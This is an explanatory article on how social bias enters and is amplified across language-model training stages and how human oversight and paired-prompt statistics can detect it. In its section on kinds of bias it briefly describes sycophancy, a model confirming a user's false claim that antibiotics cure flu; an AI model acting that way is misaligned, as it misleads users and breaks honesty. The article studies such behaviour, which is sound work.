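# Human oversight across the training pipeline as a check on bias amplification in language models

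## Training stages, bias amplification and human oversight explained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build it in stages, each using its own data and starting from the model the previous stage produced, so a bias that enters early can persist into the finished product and can change along the way. A biased model might, for example, link a nationality with laziness, or score two otherwise identical job applications differently because the names differ.

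People choose the training text, write example answers, compare outputs and test the model before release. Policymakers treat such work as important. As Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. How much this work protects against bias depends on what those people can see and change, which differs from stage to stage.

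### From raw text to a released model

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because the Allen Institute for AI, which developed it, published the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the model in *Olmo 3*. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through all the usual stages.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Two shorter runs of the same kind followed, one on 100 billion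 tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave reliably as an assistant. Because the only target so far is the next token, the training signal does not distinguish fair sentences from slurs.

The later stages are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts tokens, but it now trains on prompts paired with answers that the developers want it to imitate. Olmo 3 Think used about 2.3 million examples. Many of the prompts came from people, including real conversations with chatbots. The answers, with their reasoning, came largely from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

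Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. In commercial practice, developers repeat this process, updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go.

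Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shorter route that skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Think was trained this way on 200,000 pairs, and no person chose the preferred answers. Ettinger and colleagues took each preferred answer from a strong model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from a much weaker one with 0.6 billion, so "preference" in the name of the stage need not refer to a human preference.

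The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A maths answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while code has to pass a set of tests. Olmo 3 Think trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage. Roughly a fifth were general chat, where no simple program can separate good answers from bad ones, so another language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

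Throughout post-training, the developers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and compared them on standard tests. After SFT and DPO, they also asked the candidate checkpoints informal "vibe-test" questions and read the replies before choosing which checkpoint to continue with.

Other developers order the training stages differently. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, trained five specialist copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and only then applied SFT. The team also generated roughly ten trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so any biases in other models' output can enter at the first stage. Anyone checking a model for bias needs to know the order of stages actually used to train it, which may differ from the textbook order.

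### What counts as bias

The UK government's guidance paper *LLM Bias* defines bias as "the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives, or outcomes over others". This is close to what a checker needs, but it doesn't exclude differences that are justified. A model that recommends prostate checks only to people who have a prostate is right to treat groups differently. Bias is better defined as a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups, or a systematic tilt towards some opinions or answers, that the task does not justify.

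Stereotyped association is the most familiar kind of bias. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested for it with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as one describing Italy as full of lazy people and another as full of diligent people. A model has a bias if it gives the stereotyped version the higher probability in well over half of many such pairs, though a single preference for "lazy" is weak evidence.

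A model's unequal treatment of people appears when it makes or supports decisions. In the hiring experiments from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones.

A model has skewed opinions when it leans to one side on questions where people reasonably disagree. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 200 survey questions on which the majority answers of two American political groups differ. A model's opinions lean toward one group if its answers match that group's majority far more often than the other's.

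Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the facts. If a user writes that antibiotics cure flu and asks for confirmation, a sycophantic model confirms it, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. This is a systematic bias toward whatever view the user expresses, and it need not involve a demographic group.

### Inherited, amplified, new or over-corrected

The idea that training can enlarge a bias is older than chatbots. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied software that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. In the training photographs of cooking, the cook was a woman about 67 per cent of the time. When the trained model labelled new photographs, it labelled the cook as a woman 84 per cent of the time. The researchers assumed that the new photographs had the same mix as the training ones, so they attributed the extra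 17 points to the model. The increase for cooking was unusually large. The average across all activities was about 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any increase.

Zhao and colleagues point to a simpler problem, image classification, in which it is easy to see how a model can end up more skewed than its data. When a picture is unclear, a classifier trained only for accuracy does best by guessing the more common label. If two-thirds of cooks are women, that means guessing "woman" for every blurred photograph of a cook, so the classifier ends up labeling more than two-thirds of cooks as women.

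In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran controlled experiments on image classifiers. They created two artificial groups by inverting some of the images, and varied how strongly group membership correlated with the label the model had to predict. The model amplified nothing when the two were uncorrelated, but consistently exaggerated a partial correlation. It did so mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label, which suggests that the model used group membership as a shortcut. The experiments show that amplification can happen, but we can infer little from them about its size in a chatbot, because a language model writes free text with no single label to count.

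Any claim of amplification needs a stated reference, which can be the training data, the previous checkpoint or the real world. In an invented example, men are 60 per cent of the doctors in the training text, 75 per cent of the doctors in a base model's stories, and 70 per cent after SFT. SFT has reduced the bias compared with the previous checkpoint, but the model still exaggerates the skew in its training text. A model with zero amplification is as biased as its reference, so, as Hall and colleagues stress, zero amplification does not mean zero bias.

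A training stage can amplify a bias relative to the previous checkpoint or leave it roughly unchanged, in which case the bias is inherited. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes were usually inherited, since the models acquired them early in pretraining and largely kept them.

A training stage can also introduce a new bias, for example through answers written by another model. Ettinger and colleagues apparently saw this risk, since the examples they filtered out of the SFT data included some whose reasoning excessively reflected Chinese political values. But a new bias can be hard to distinguish from an amplified one. In the hiring experiments, group membership had only a weak effect in pretrained models and a stronger one after post-training. A less sensitive test might have found no effect in the base models, which would have made the bias look new.

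Training against a bias can over-correct, pushing the model past neutral to favour the other group. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of six models on three decision tasks, in which all 22 gender biases found favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. Safety training that overshot is one possible cause, but the study did not test this, which would require comparing a base model with its post-trained version. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes recruiting tests in which job adverts with inclusive wording led most models to score non-White candidates higher than White ones, by up to 2.03 points. Scholars dispute whether such a tilt is a bias, and some would call it a remedy. The scores also depended on wording, and under adverts with coded exclusionary language, the model Mistral scored non-White candidates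 1.27 points lower.

### What people can see and change

Human review means that a person examines data, labels, scores or model outputs. Human oversight is review together with the authority to change the data, the training or the decision to release. A developer can therefore employ many reviewers and still have little oversight. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a mere observer is not enough, since someone without the means to intervene cannot prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues likewise define oversight as monitoring plus intervention. They had systems already in use in mind, but they count retraining and redesign as interventions, so their definition can also cover the training pipeline.

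| Stage | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Samples of documents; filter rules and what they remove | Sources, filters, the share of each kind of text |
| SFT | Prompts and demonstrations | Individual examples, the instructions to writers, the choice of models that supply answers |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers | Which answer wins, who does the rating, the rating instructions |
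| Reward model (RLHF only) | Scores for test answers | The comparisons behind the scores; the reward model itself |
| RLVR | Tasks, checking rules, graded attempts | The tasks, the checker, the instructions to a judge model |
| Release | Outputs and test results of a checkpoint | Which checkpoint to ship, further training, delay or refusal |

People can review far less of the data in the stages towards the top of the table. Someone reading 300 tokens a minute without stopping would need more than 37,000 years to read Olmo 3's pretraining text, so people oversee that data through filter rules and samples. Even for the smaller post-training sets, Ettinger and colleagues relied mostly on automatic filters, supplemented by the vibe-tests and some manual filtering of chat prompts.

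Human oversight can reduce bias only if the reviewer can see the bias and judges it correctly, and that judgment changes the training or the release. Gaube and colleagues give much the same requirements for catching errors in general: detectable errors, capable overseers and interventions that work.

Reviewers can miss bias more easily than one might expect. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, 2026) gives an example from India. A model declines to choose when asked whether a Brahmin, a member of a high caste, or a Chamar, a member of a low caste, should lead a temple committee. But it picks the Brahmin when asked to fill in the blank in a sentence about a person "considered pure and sacred". A reviewer who reads only replies to the first kind of question will miss this bias. Other biases do not show in any single item. A rater looking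 at one rejected job application cannot know that the same application would have passed under another name. Detecting that bias requires counting the outcomes over many matched pairs of applications.

A reviewer may miss a visible bias because they share it, or because they don't know enough about caste, for example, to notice what "pure" implies. Reviewers who are shown a machine's suggestion are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept the suggestion without checking it enough. Reviewers also need the developer to decide beforehand what counts as bias. Otherwise, two conscientious people could reach opposite verdicts on a recruiting model that scores minority candidates two points higher, and the outcome would depend on which of them reviewed it.

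The last condition is about power and timing. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is not connected to anything. In training, the equivalent might be a rater's label that a later filter discards, or a test report that arrives after the launch. Timing also affects how much work it takes to act on a finding. Training and evaluating the initial Olmo 3 Think 32B took roughly 56 days, of which pretraining and its two follow-up runs took about 47. A reviewer who discovers a stereotype at the end can ask for another round of SFT, which took about two days, but removing the stereotype from the pretraining text means restarting training from the beginning.

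## Measuring whether a training stage has increased bias

Redoing SFT takes days and redoing pretraining takes weeks, so a developer who finds a bias needs to know which stage increased it. To find out, the checker chooses a reference to compare the model with, writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, runs them on the checkpoints from before and after the stage, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

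### Choosing the reference

As the invented example of the doctors showed, whether a model is judged biased depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with the previous checkpoint isolates the effect of one training stage. Comparing it with its training data tests whether its output exaggerates patterns in that data, and comparing it with real-world statistics tests whether its output misrepresents the world.

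In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write short stories about people in 15 jobs. They left each person's gender open and counted how often the model made the person a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds that the person was a woman were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. Odds 2.31 times as high would raise the share of women in a job from 50 per cent to about 70 per cent. In all but the most male-dominated jobs, the stories also contained more women than US employment statistics would suggest.

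For most of the 15 jobs, however, the majority of mentions in the SFT data referred to men. Measured against those mentions, the model did not amplify the skew in its data, because it moved in the opposite direction. But the result depends on what is counted in the training data. Across the whole SFT set, female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7 per cent more common than male ones, and against that count the model does appear to amplify the skew.

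None of these references is automatically the right target. Gadhia and colleagues say that models need not match the labour market, and a developer might reasonably want an even split instead. The checker should choose the reference before seeing any results and report it next to every number, so that the developer can't pick whichever comparison looks best.

### A score for amplification

Liu and colleagues turned the comparison with the training data into a formula. In their experiments, every training example carries the majority opinion of one of two groups, so they know exactly what share of the data holds each group's view. After training, they give the model survey questions and calculate an agreement score, which is the number of answers matching group 1's majority opinion divided by the number matching either group's. The amplification score compares agreement with the data share:

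- If group 1's view makes up more than half of the data, amplification = agreement − data share.
- If it makes up less than half, amplification = data share − agreement.

Suppose 70 per cent of the data reflects group 1's view and the trained model's answers match that view on 85 per cent of questions. The score is 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15. The highest possible score is +0.30, for a model whose answers match group 1's view every time. If only 30 per cent of the data reflects group 1's view and the model's answers match it 15 per cent of the time, the subtraction is reversed and the score is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. In both cases, a positive score means that the model's answers lean further towards the majority view than the data does. An evenly split dataset has no score because neither view is in the majority.

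A model that scores zero is still as biased as its data, and a negative score can hide a new bias. If 70 per cent of the training data favoured group 1 but the model sided with group 1 only 20 per cent of the time, the score would be −0.50, even though the model now strongly favours group 2. The calculation also excludes answers that match neither group, so a model with 17 answers matching group 1, 3 matching group 2 and 180 matching neither gets the same agreement score as a model with 170 and 30. It therefore makes sense to publish the agreement score and the raw counts alongside this score.

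Counting only a model's most probable answer can also produce a false finding of amplification. A model that reproduced the proportions in its data exactly, and gave the majority view a probability of 70 per cent on every question, would still score +0.30 because the majority view would always be its top answer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the calculation with the full probabilities, and the amplification remained.

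### Writing and running paired prompts

If two prompts differ in anything besides the group, the checker cannot tell what caused a difference in the answers. The prompts can state the group, as Gadhia and colleagues did in a second set about a male or female carpenter, nurse and so on, or they can imply it. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) took real first messages from ChatGPT users and generated new answers to each one, changing only the user's stored name. Implied groups can expose covert bias, which direct questions may miss. But a name also hints at age, class and religion, so a checker needs many names per group. Eloundou and colleagues used 30 for gender and 320 for comparisons involving race.

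The checker also needs many differently worded prompts. One of the ChatGPT requests was for 5 projects "for ECE", which can refer to education or engineering. The mix of answers depended on the user's name, but the difference vanished when the researchers replaced "5" with "some". A test that used only one of these wordings would have given a misleading result. The options in multiple-choice prompts also need to be in random order, because models can favour a position. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) shuffled the options and collected ten answers to every prompt.

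Ideally both checkpoints receive identical prompts, but this is difficult when one is a base model. Gadhia and colleagues gave the base model a description ending in the opening words of a story, and instructed the later checkpoints to write one. The jump in female characters between the base model and SFT could therefore come partly from the change of wording. Running the later checkpoints on the base model's wording as well would separate the effect of wording from the effect of training. The comparisons among SFT, DPO and RLVR don't have this problem, but their uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, so the evidence for a further rise after SFT is weaker than the steadily growing odds suggest.

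Checking the bias test itself is also worthwhile. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this for a test of changes in traits such as self-interest and compliance with harmful requests. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. Kaplan then trained models on medical advice in which a known share was harmful, to see how large that share had to be before the test detected a change. Both checks would also apply to tests for social bias. The second could use Liu and colleagues' training sets, in which the share of one group's opinions ranges from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

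Kaplan's experiment also gives a reason to test reasoning models in more than one setting. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful answered no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning switched off, answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. Nobody has shown that reasoning masks social bias in the same way, though Liu and colleagues measured less amplification when their models reasoned first. A checker who tests only the default setting could miss a change that users will encounter when an operator turns reasoning off to save money.

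### Why reading single answers is not enough

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a pair of responses, one to a woman and one to a man, can look biased even when the chatbot is unbiased. Suppose a chatbot asked for "ECE" project ideas interprets the term as education half the time and as engineering half the time, regardless of who asks. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, they will get the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

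A reviewer who reads only the woman's answer has nothing to object to, as with the rejected job application described earlier. Seeing the man's answer next to it would not help much, since such pairs often occur by chance. The reviewer has to count many pairs to find out whether one kind of pair is more common than the other.

Real differences can be very small. In random English chats, Eloundou and colleagues measured net harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 pairs for every OpenAI model they tested. Someone who read a thousand pairs might well find none, and couldn't tell a single case from an accident. Other differences, such as slightly simpler language for one group, were detectable only across many thousands of chats. Even differences this small could matter when a model has hundreds of millions of users.

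### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. Suppose a model makes the stereotyped choice in 60 per cent of prompts before a stage, and the checker wants to be able to detect a rise to 65 per cent. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real rise of this size 80 per cent of the time. The second figure is the test's power. These two choices contribute the constants 1.96 and 0.84. If the answers of the two checkpoints are unrelated, each checkpoint needs

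n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470 prompts.

The middle bracket is the random variation in the choices at the two checkpoints. The formula divides by the square of the rise, so detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many prompts.

If a checker observes a rise of five points on 1,470 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.5 to 8.5 points. On 200 prompts, it would be about −4.5 to +14.5 points, so the checker could not rule out that bias had fallen.

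Using the same prompts for both checkpoints usually reduces the number needed, because a prompt that draws a stereotyped choice from one checkpoint often draws it from the next. The checker can then analyse the change prompt by prompt, which cancels out much of the variation between prompts. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.5, roughly 730 prompts are enough. Checking whether a gap between two groups has widened takes more prompts, because it involves four rates instead of two. If the answers are unrelated, it takes about twice as many, each in both versions.

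The prompts also have to be independent. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. By that rule, 1,470 prompts made from six wordings of 245 questions count as only 245 independent prompts. Miller found that ignoring such groupings on one reading-comprehension benchmark made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty, too small by a factor of three. Repeating the same question is no substitute for adding new ones, because it averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the chance variation in which questions the checker chose. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that calculates the required number of prompts and allows for this kind of dependence.

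### When tests disagree

The easiest tests to run do not require the model to write anything. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two common benchmarks, contain sentence pairs like the earlier one about lazy and diligent Italians, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. Researchers can run these tests as easily on a base model as on a finished assistant, which makes them convenient for comparing stages.

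However, users see what a model writes and decides, and sentence probabilities predict that poorly. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison across hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias inside a model and bias in its applications. *The Birth of Bias* (van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues, 2022) studied a small model trained on Wikipedia, comparing the gender associations of job titles in its internal representations with its behaviour on a sentence-similarity task. The correlation was about 0.6 after training, and the similarity results were erratic early on. The two measures are related, but a training stage could still improve one and not the other.

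Measured bias also depends on the format of the task. In tests of models that handle both images and text, *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the least bias on exam-style questions, more when the model had to explain a term, and the most in stories. Eloundou and colleagues also found the highest rates of harmful stereotypes in open-ended tasks such as story writing. A developer who relies on multiple-choice tests will probably underestimate the bias in free text.

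Two benchmarks of the same type can also disagree. Yahia and colleagues compared a model trained on a filtered web collection with one trained on a more strictly filtered version. With stricter filtering, the CrowS-Pairs score was 1.85 points lower and the StereoSet score was 1.00 point higher. But each score had a margin of error of more than two points in either direction, so there may have been no real change in either.

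Early checkpoints also have trouble with question formats. BBQ is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, such as whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes in high school, when the text does not say. Yahia and colleagues found that early checkpoints often failed to give a valid answer, even after seeing five worked examples. Others favoured a particular letter. The benchmark spreads the stereotyped person and the other person evenly over the letters, so a model that always answers "A" will pick each about equally often and have a bias score close to zero. If the score rises later, the model may only have learned to answer the questions.

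A less obvious weakness of sentence-probability scores is that 50 per cent is not always neutral. Yahia and colleagues tested an untrained version of OLMo 2 1B, which assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in only 21 per cent of the pairs about religion and 27 per cent of those about sexual orientation. An untrained model cannot have learned to avoid stereotypes, so these low scores must come from the sentences themselves, probably from differences in word length. The change in score between checkpoints is therefore more informative than the distance from 50 per cent.

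### What an overall score hides

An average bias score can hide bias in individual categories. Yahia and colleagues calculated average CrowS-Pairs scores for ten versions of Pythia 410M, a small research model. The overall average was 51 per cent, which suggests almost no bias, but the average was 72 per cent for disability and 38 per cent for religion. Part of the religion figure may come from the wording of the test sentences, but the overall score still hides the disability figure. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary test of seven traits, two shifted noticeably while the overall score did not change.

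*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) describes clipping individual scores before averaging, so that preferences against a stereotype cannot cancel preferences for one. However, clipping also discards evidence of over-correction. Reporting each category separately, with its direction, avoids both problems.

Reporting each category separately makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent categories and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Standard statistical corrections reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each category. Increases are also harder to detect in small categories. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs in total, enough to detect a five-point change, but only 72 concern physical appearance. By the calculation above, a rise from 60 per cent must be about 21 points or more to be reliably detected with 72 prompts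 per checkpoint.

### Variation between training runs

The ten Pythia models differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores still varied by 3.94 points. Their scores for physical appearance varied by 19.44 points, from 45.83 to 65.28 per cent, a difference of 14 of the category's 72 pairs. Someone who compared the two most extreme models, without knowing that only the seed differed, might conclude that one training recipe had taught the model stereotypes about people's looks.

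A confidence interval based on the number of prompts estimates how much the result would change with different prompts, not with another training run. A single run is enough to decide whether one particular checkpoint is more biased than the one before it, but a developer has to repeat the training with several seeds to claim that a type of training data increases bias in general. Yahia and colleagues varied the seed only in pretraining, so their figures do not measure how much the results of SFT or preference training would vary.

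### Conditions for amplification in image classifiers

In earlier work, Hall and colleagues used image classifiers to study when amplification occurs. They found that it depended on model size as well as the two conditions already described, a partial correlation and an easily recognised group. Amplification was lowest in models of intermediate capacity and higher in both smaller and larger ones. Hall and colleagues suspected that small models rely on the easiest available cue, while large models have enough capacity to learn the group as well as the label and use both to become more confident. Amplification was also lower for very small and very large training sets than for those in between.

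Amplification also changed a great deal during training. It was strongest early on, when the classifier had learned to recognise the easy group cue but not yet the label. When the researchers made the label easy and the group difficult, early training dampened the bias instead.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Hall and colleagues listed language modelling as a subject for further work, and the early peak does not match the lasting stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues found in language models. Still, the image experiments are a good reason to test several checkpoints within a stage, since a single checkpoint can exaggerate or understate the stage's effect.

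### Where people are needed

Software can run the prompts and count the results, but people have to check that the prompts test what they are meant to. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) warns that many bias benchmarks contain large numbers of ambiguous, unclear or nonsensical examples. One pair of sentences in StereoSet contrasts an Asian chess player with a Hispanic one. A model's preference for one sentence could reflect a stereotype or just how often the words occur together. Kaplan reviewed every question against written criteria, one of which was that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. Bias prompts need the same kind of review, preferably by several people, including some who know the group concerned.

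Nobody can read tens of thousands of stories, so an automatic classifier labels them, and people also have to check the classifier. Gadhia and colleagues tested theirs on stories for which they had specified the character's gender. It gave the right label for 90.5 per cent of them, no gender for 4.0 per cent and the wrong gender for 5.5 per cent. Counting pronouns would have missed the roughly 16 per cent of stories that were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

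Judging whether a difference is a harmful stereotype is harder, and there is no correct answer for the classifier to match. Eloundou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of paid raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. A developer who had checked GPT-4o on gender alone would have trusted it too much on race. When the prompt showed which answer had gone to which group, GPT-4o also labelled almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the groups. Leaving the groups out of the prompt reduced this problem.

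Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect change, because its errors cancel out if they are the same before and after training. This is mostly right, although random errors shrink the measured change. If a classifier mislabels 5 per cent of stereotyped answers and 5 per cent of the others, a true rise of five percentage points will appear as 4.5. The more serious danger is that the errors change. Post-training alters a model's style as well as its content, and a classifier that accurately labels an assistant's tidy prose may make more mistakes on a base model's rambling text. People should therefore check a sample of labels from every checkpoint, without knowing which checkpoint or group each answer came from.

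## Which training stages have been found to increase bias

Pretraining gives a model its stereotyped associations, and post-training mostly leaves them in place. But post-training, and SFT in particular, can greatly change what the model writes, whom it selects and which opinions it expresses. Several research groups have tested successive checkpoints of open models, and their conclusions differ mostly because they measured different things. One group concludes that bias forms in pretraining and hardly changes afterwards, while others report large shifts during post-training.

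### Stereotypes form early in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, on more than 780 checkpoints. They followed OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through every training stage and scored it mainly on the sentence pairs of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Before training, the version with 1 billion parameters preferred the stereotyped sentence in 46.1 per cent of the CrowS-Pairs. This rose to 54.9 per cent by step 10,000, when the model had processed 21 billion of its 4 trillion tokens, and to 58.1 per cent by step 130,000. The score was 59.7 per cent when pretraining ended after about 1.9 million steps, so most of the increase came in the first 7 per cent of pretraining. Larger versions of OLMo 2 and the unrelated model Pythia 1B also acquired their stereotypes early.

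The model's bias scores rose while it was learning basic language skills. Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, its CrowS-Pairs score had a correlation of 0.90 with its performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On its own, this is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that climb early and then level off will be correlated.

A second analysis, of which words occur together in the training text, is more informative. For the pair about lazy and diligent Italians, the researchers counted how often "lazy" appeared within 40 words of "Italy", and compared this with the number expected if the two words were scattered independently. The measure is called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

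PMI = log₂ (observed frequency of the two words together ÷ frequency expected by chance)

If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as expected and "diligent" half as often, their PMI values are +1 and −1, and the difference of 2 means the text favours the stereotype. Yahia and colleagues calculated this difference for every sentence pair. They then tested whether the model favoured the stereotype more strongly in pairs where the text favoured it more, after controlling for sentence length and word frequency. The untrained model showed no such relationship, but a statistically significant one appeared by step 2,000, strengthened quickly and persisted through post-training.

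This suggests that a model picks up stereotypes the same way it learns that "salt" goes with "pepper", although the evidence is only a correlation based on a sample of the pretraining text. The result fits an earlier study by Itay Itzhak and colleagues of cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment also found in people. According to Yahia and colleagues, that study identified pretraining as the leading cause of those biases too.

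### Post-training leaves the associations in place

After pretraining, OLMo 2 went through a shorter run called mid-training, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. The table shows the percentage of CrowS-Pairs sentence pairs in which the 1B model preferred the stereotype.

| Category (number of pairs) | End of mid-training | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,677) | 59.8 | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
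| Race (508) | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Gender (320) | 62.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Nationality (216) | 53.2 | 56.5 | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Sexual orientation (93) | 48.4 | 40.9 | 41.9 | 40.9 |

The overall score changed by less than a point at every stage, but only because changes in different categories cancelled out. The race score fell by 3.7 points, while gender rose by 3.4 and nationality by 4.6. Some of these changes may be due to chance. For example, the drop in the sexual orientation score is based on only seven pairs. Almost all the changes happened during SFT and DPO, with very little change during RLVR.

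The first column is not the released base model, OLMo 2 1B, because Yahia and colleagues found that post-training did not start from it. When they compared the models' parameters, the finished assistant closely matched the last mid-training checkpoint and bore no resemblance to the released base model. The released model had a race score of 57.9 per cent, so anyone who used it as the "before" model would have measured a fall of 1.6 points during post-training instead of 3.7. A checker needs to confirm with the developer, or from the parameters, that two checkpoints are consecutive.

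Even with similar scores, the way the model produces the stereotype could have changed. To test for this, the researchers used activation patching, which runs a sentence through the model three times. The first run is normal, and software records the activations, the numbers each layer of the model computes for each word. In the second run, random noise obscures the word "Italy", so the model loses much of the cue and its preference for "lazy" usually shrinks. The third run keeps the noise but restores the recorded activations at one word and one layer. If the preference comes back, the stereotype depends on information carried at that location.

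The result is expressed as a fraction:

recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) ÷ (normal preference − noisy preference)

If the preference is 0.30 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.25 after the restoration, the recovery is 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 75 per cent.

Yahia and colleagues looked for where three small models encode stereotypes about gender, race and profession, testing each model before and after post-training. The same locations mattered in both versions. The researchers also transplanted activations from the base model into the post-trained one, and vice versa. The transplants restored the stereotype about as well as the model's own activations did, so post-training apparently kept it in the same place and in much the same form.

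That is not very surprising, because post-training had barely altered the models' parameters. None of the models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and longer post-training of a much larger model might do more. The strength of the preferences still changed. For professions, it rose by 14.1 per cent in OLMo 2 and 9.7 per cent in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9 per cent in Llama 3.2. Because the effect of post-training on stereotypes varies between models, a developer cannot assume that another company's result will hold for its own model.

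### Stories with more women in them

Tests of what models write give a very different impression. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) studied the first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters. For 220 occupations, the study counted male and female words near the job title in samples of the pretraining text, and then in texts that three of the model's checkpoints wrote about people with those jobs.

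Women were the majority in only 28 of the 220 occupations in the pretraining text. The base model exaggerated this skew. Its female share, averaged over occupations, was 8.5 percentage points lower than in the text. After SFT the share was 10.5 points higher than in the text, and after DPO it was 27.1 points higher, with a female majority in most occupations.

Whether that counts as less bias depends on what the model is compared with. Thaler and colleagues also measured how far each occupation was from an even split, regardless of direction. The average distance was 25 points in the pretraining text, equivalent to a 75–25 split. It was 35 points in the base model, 21 after SFT and 25 after DPO. The final model was as lopsided as its pretraining text, though now mostly towards women. A developer aiming for an even split would have done better to stop after SFT.

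Some of the increase in bias between the base model and SFT may be due to the prompts. The base model completed sentences such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", whereas the later checkpoints answered requests to describe someone. But the SFT and DPO checkpoints received the same prompts, so the further rise of almost 17 points between them came from preference training, at least for this model.

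Gadhia and colleagues found an overall shift in the same direction two generations later, in Olmo 3 7B. They collected 19,200 stories, half of them from prompts that left the person's gender open. In that half, the odds of a female character rose after every stage, reaching 3.14 times the base model's after RLVR (95 per cent interval 2.14 to 4.62). The size of each step is uncertain.

The occupational stereotypes persisted in both models. In the first OLMo, the female share for scientists ended up 52 percentage points higher than in the pretraining text, but the share for construction workers rose by only 10 points. In Olmo 3, carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. Over all checkpoints, the odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter, so even tripling the odds did little to close the gap. Multiplying the odds by 3.14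 raises a female share of 50 per cent to 76 per cent, but a share of 1 per cent to only 3 per cent.

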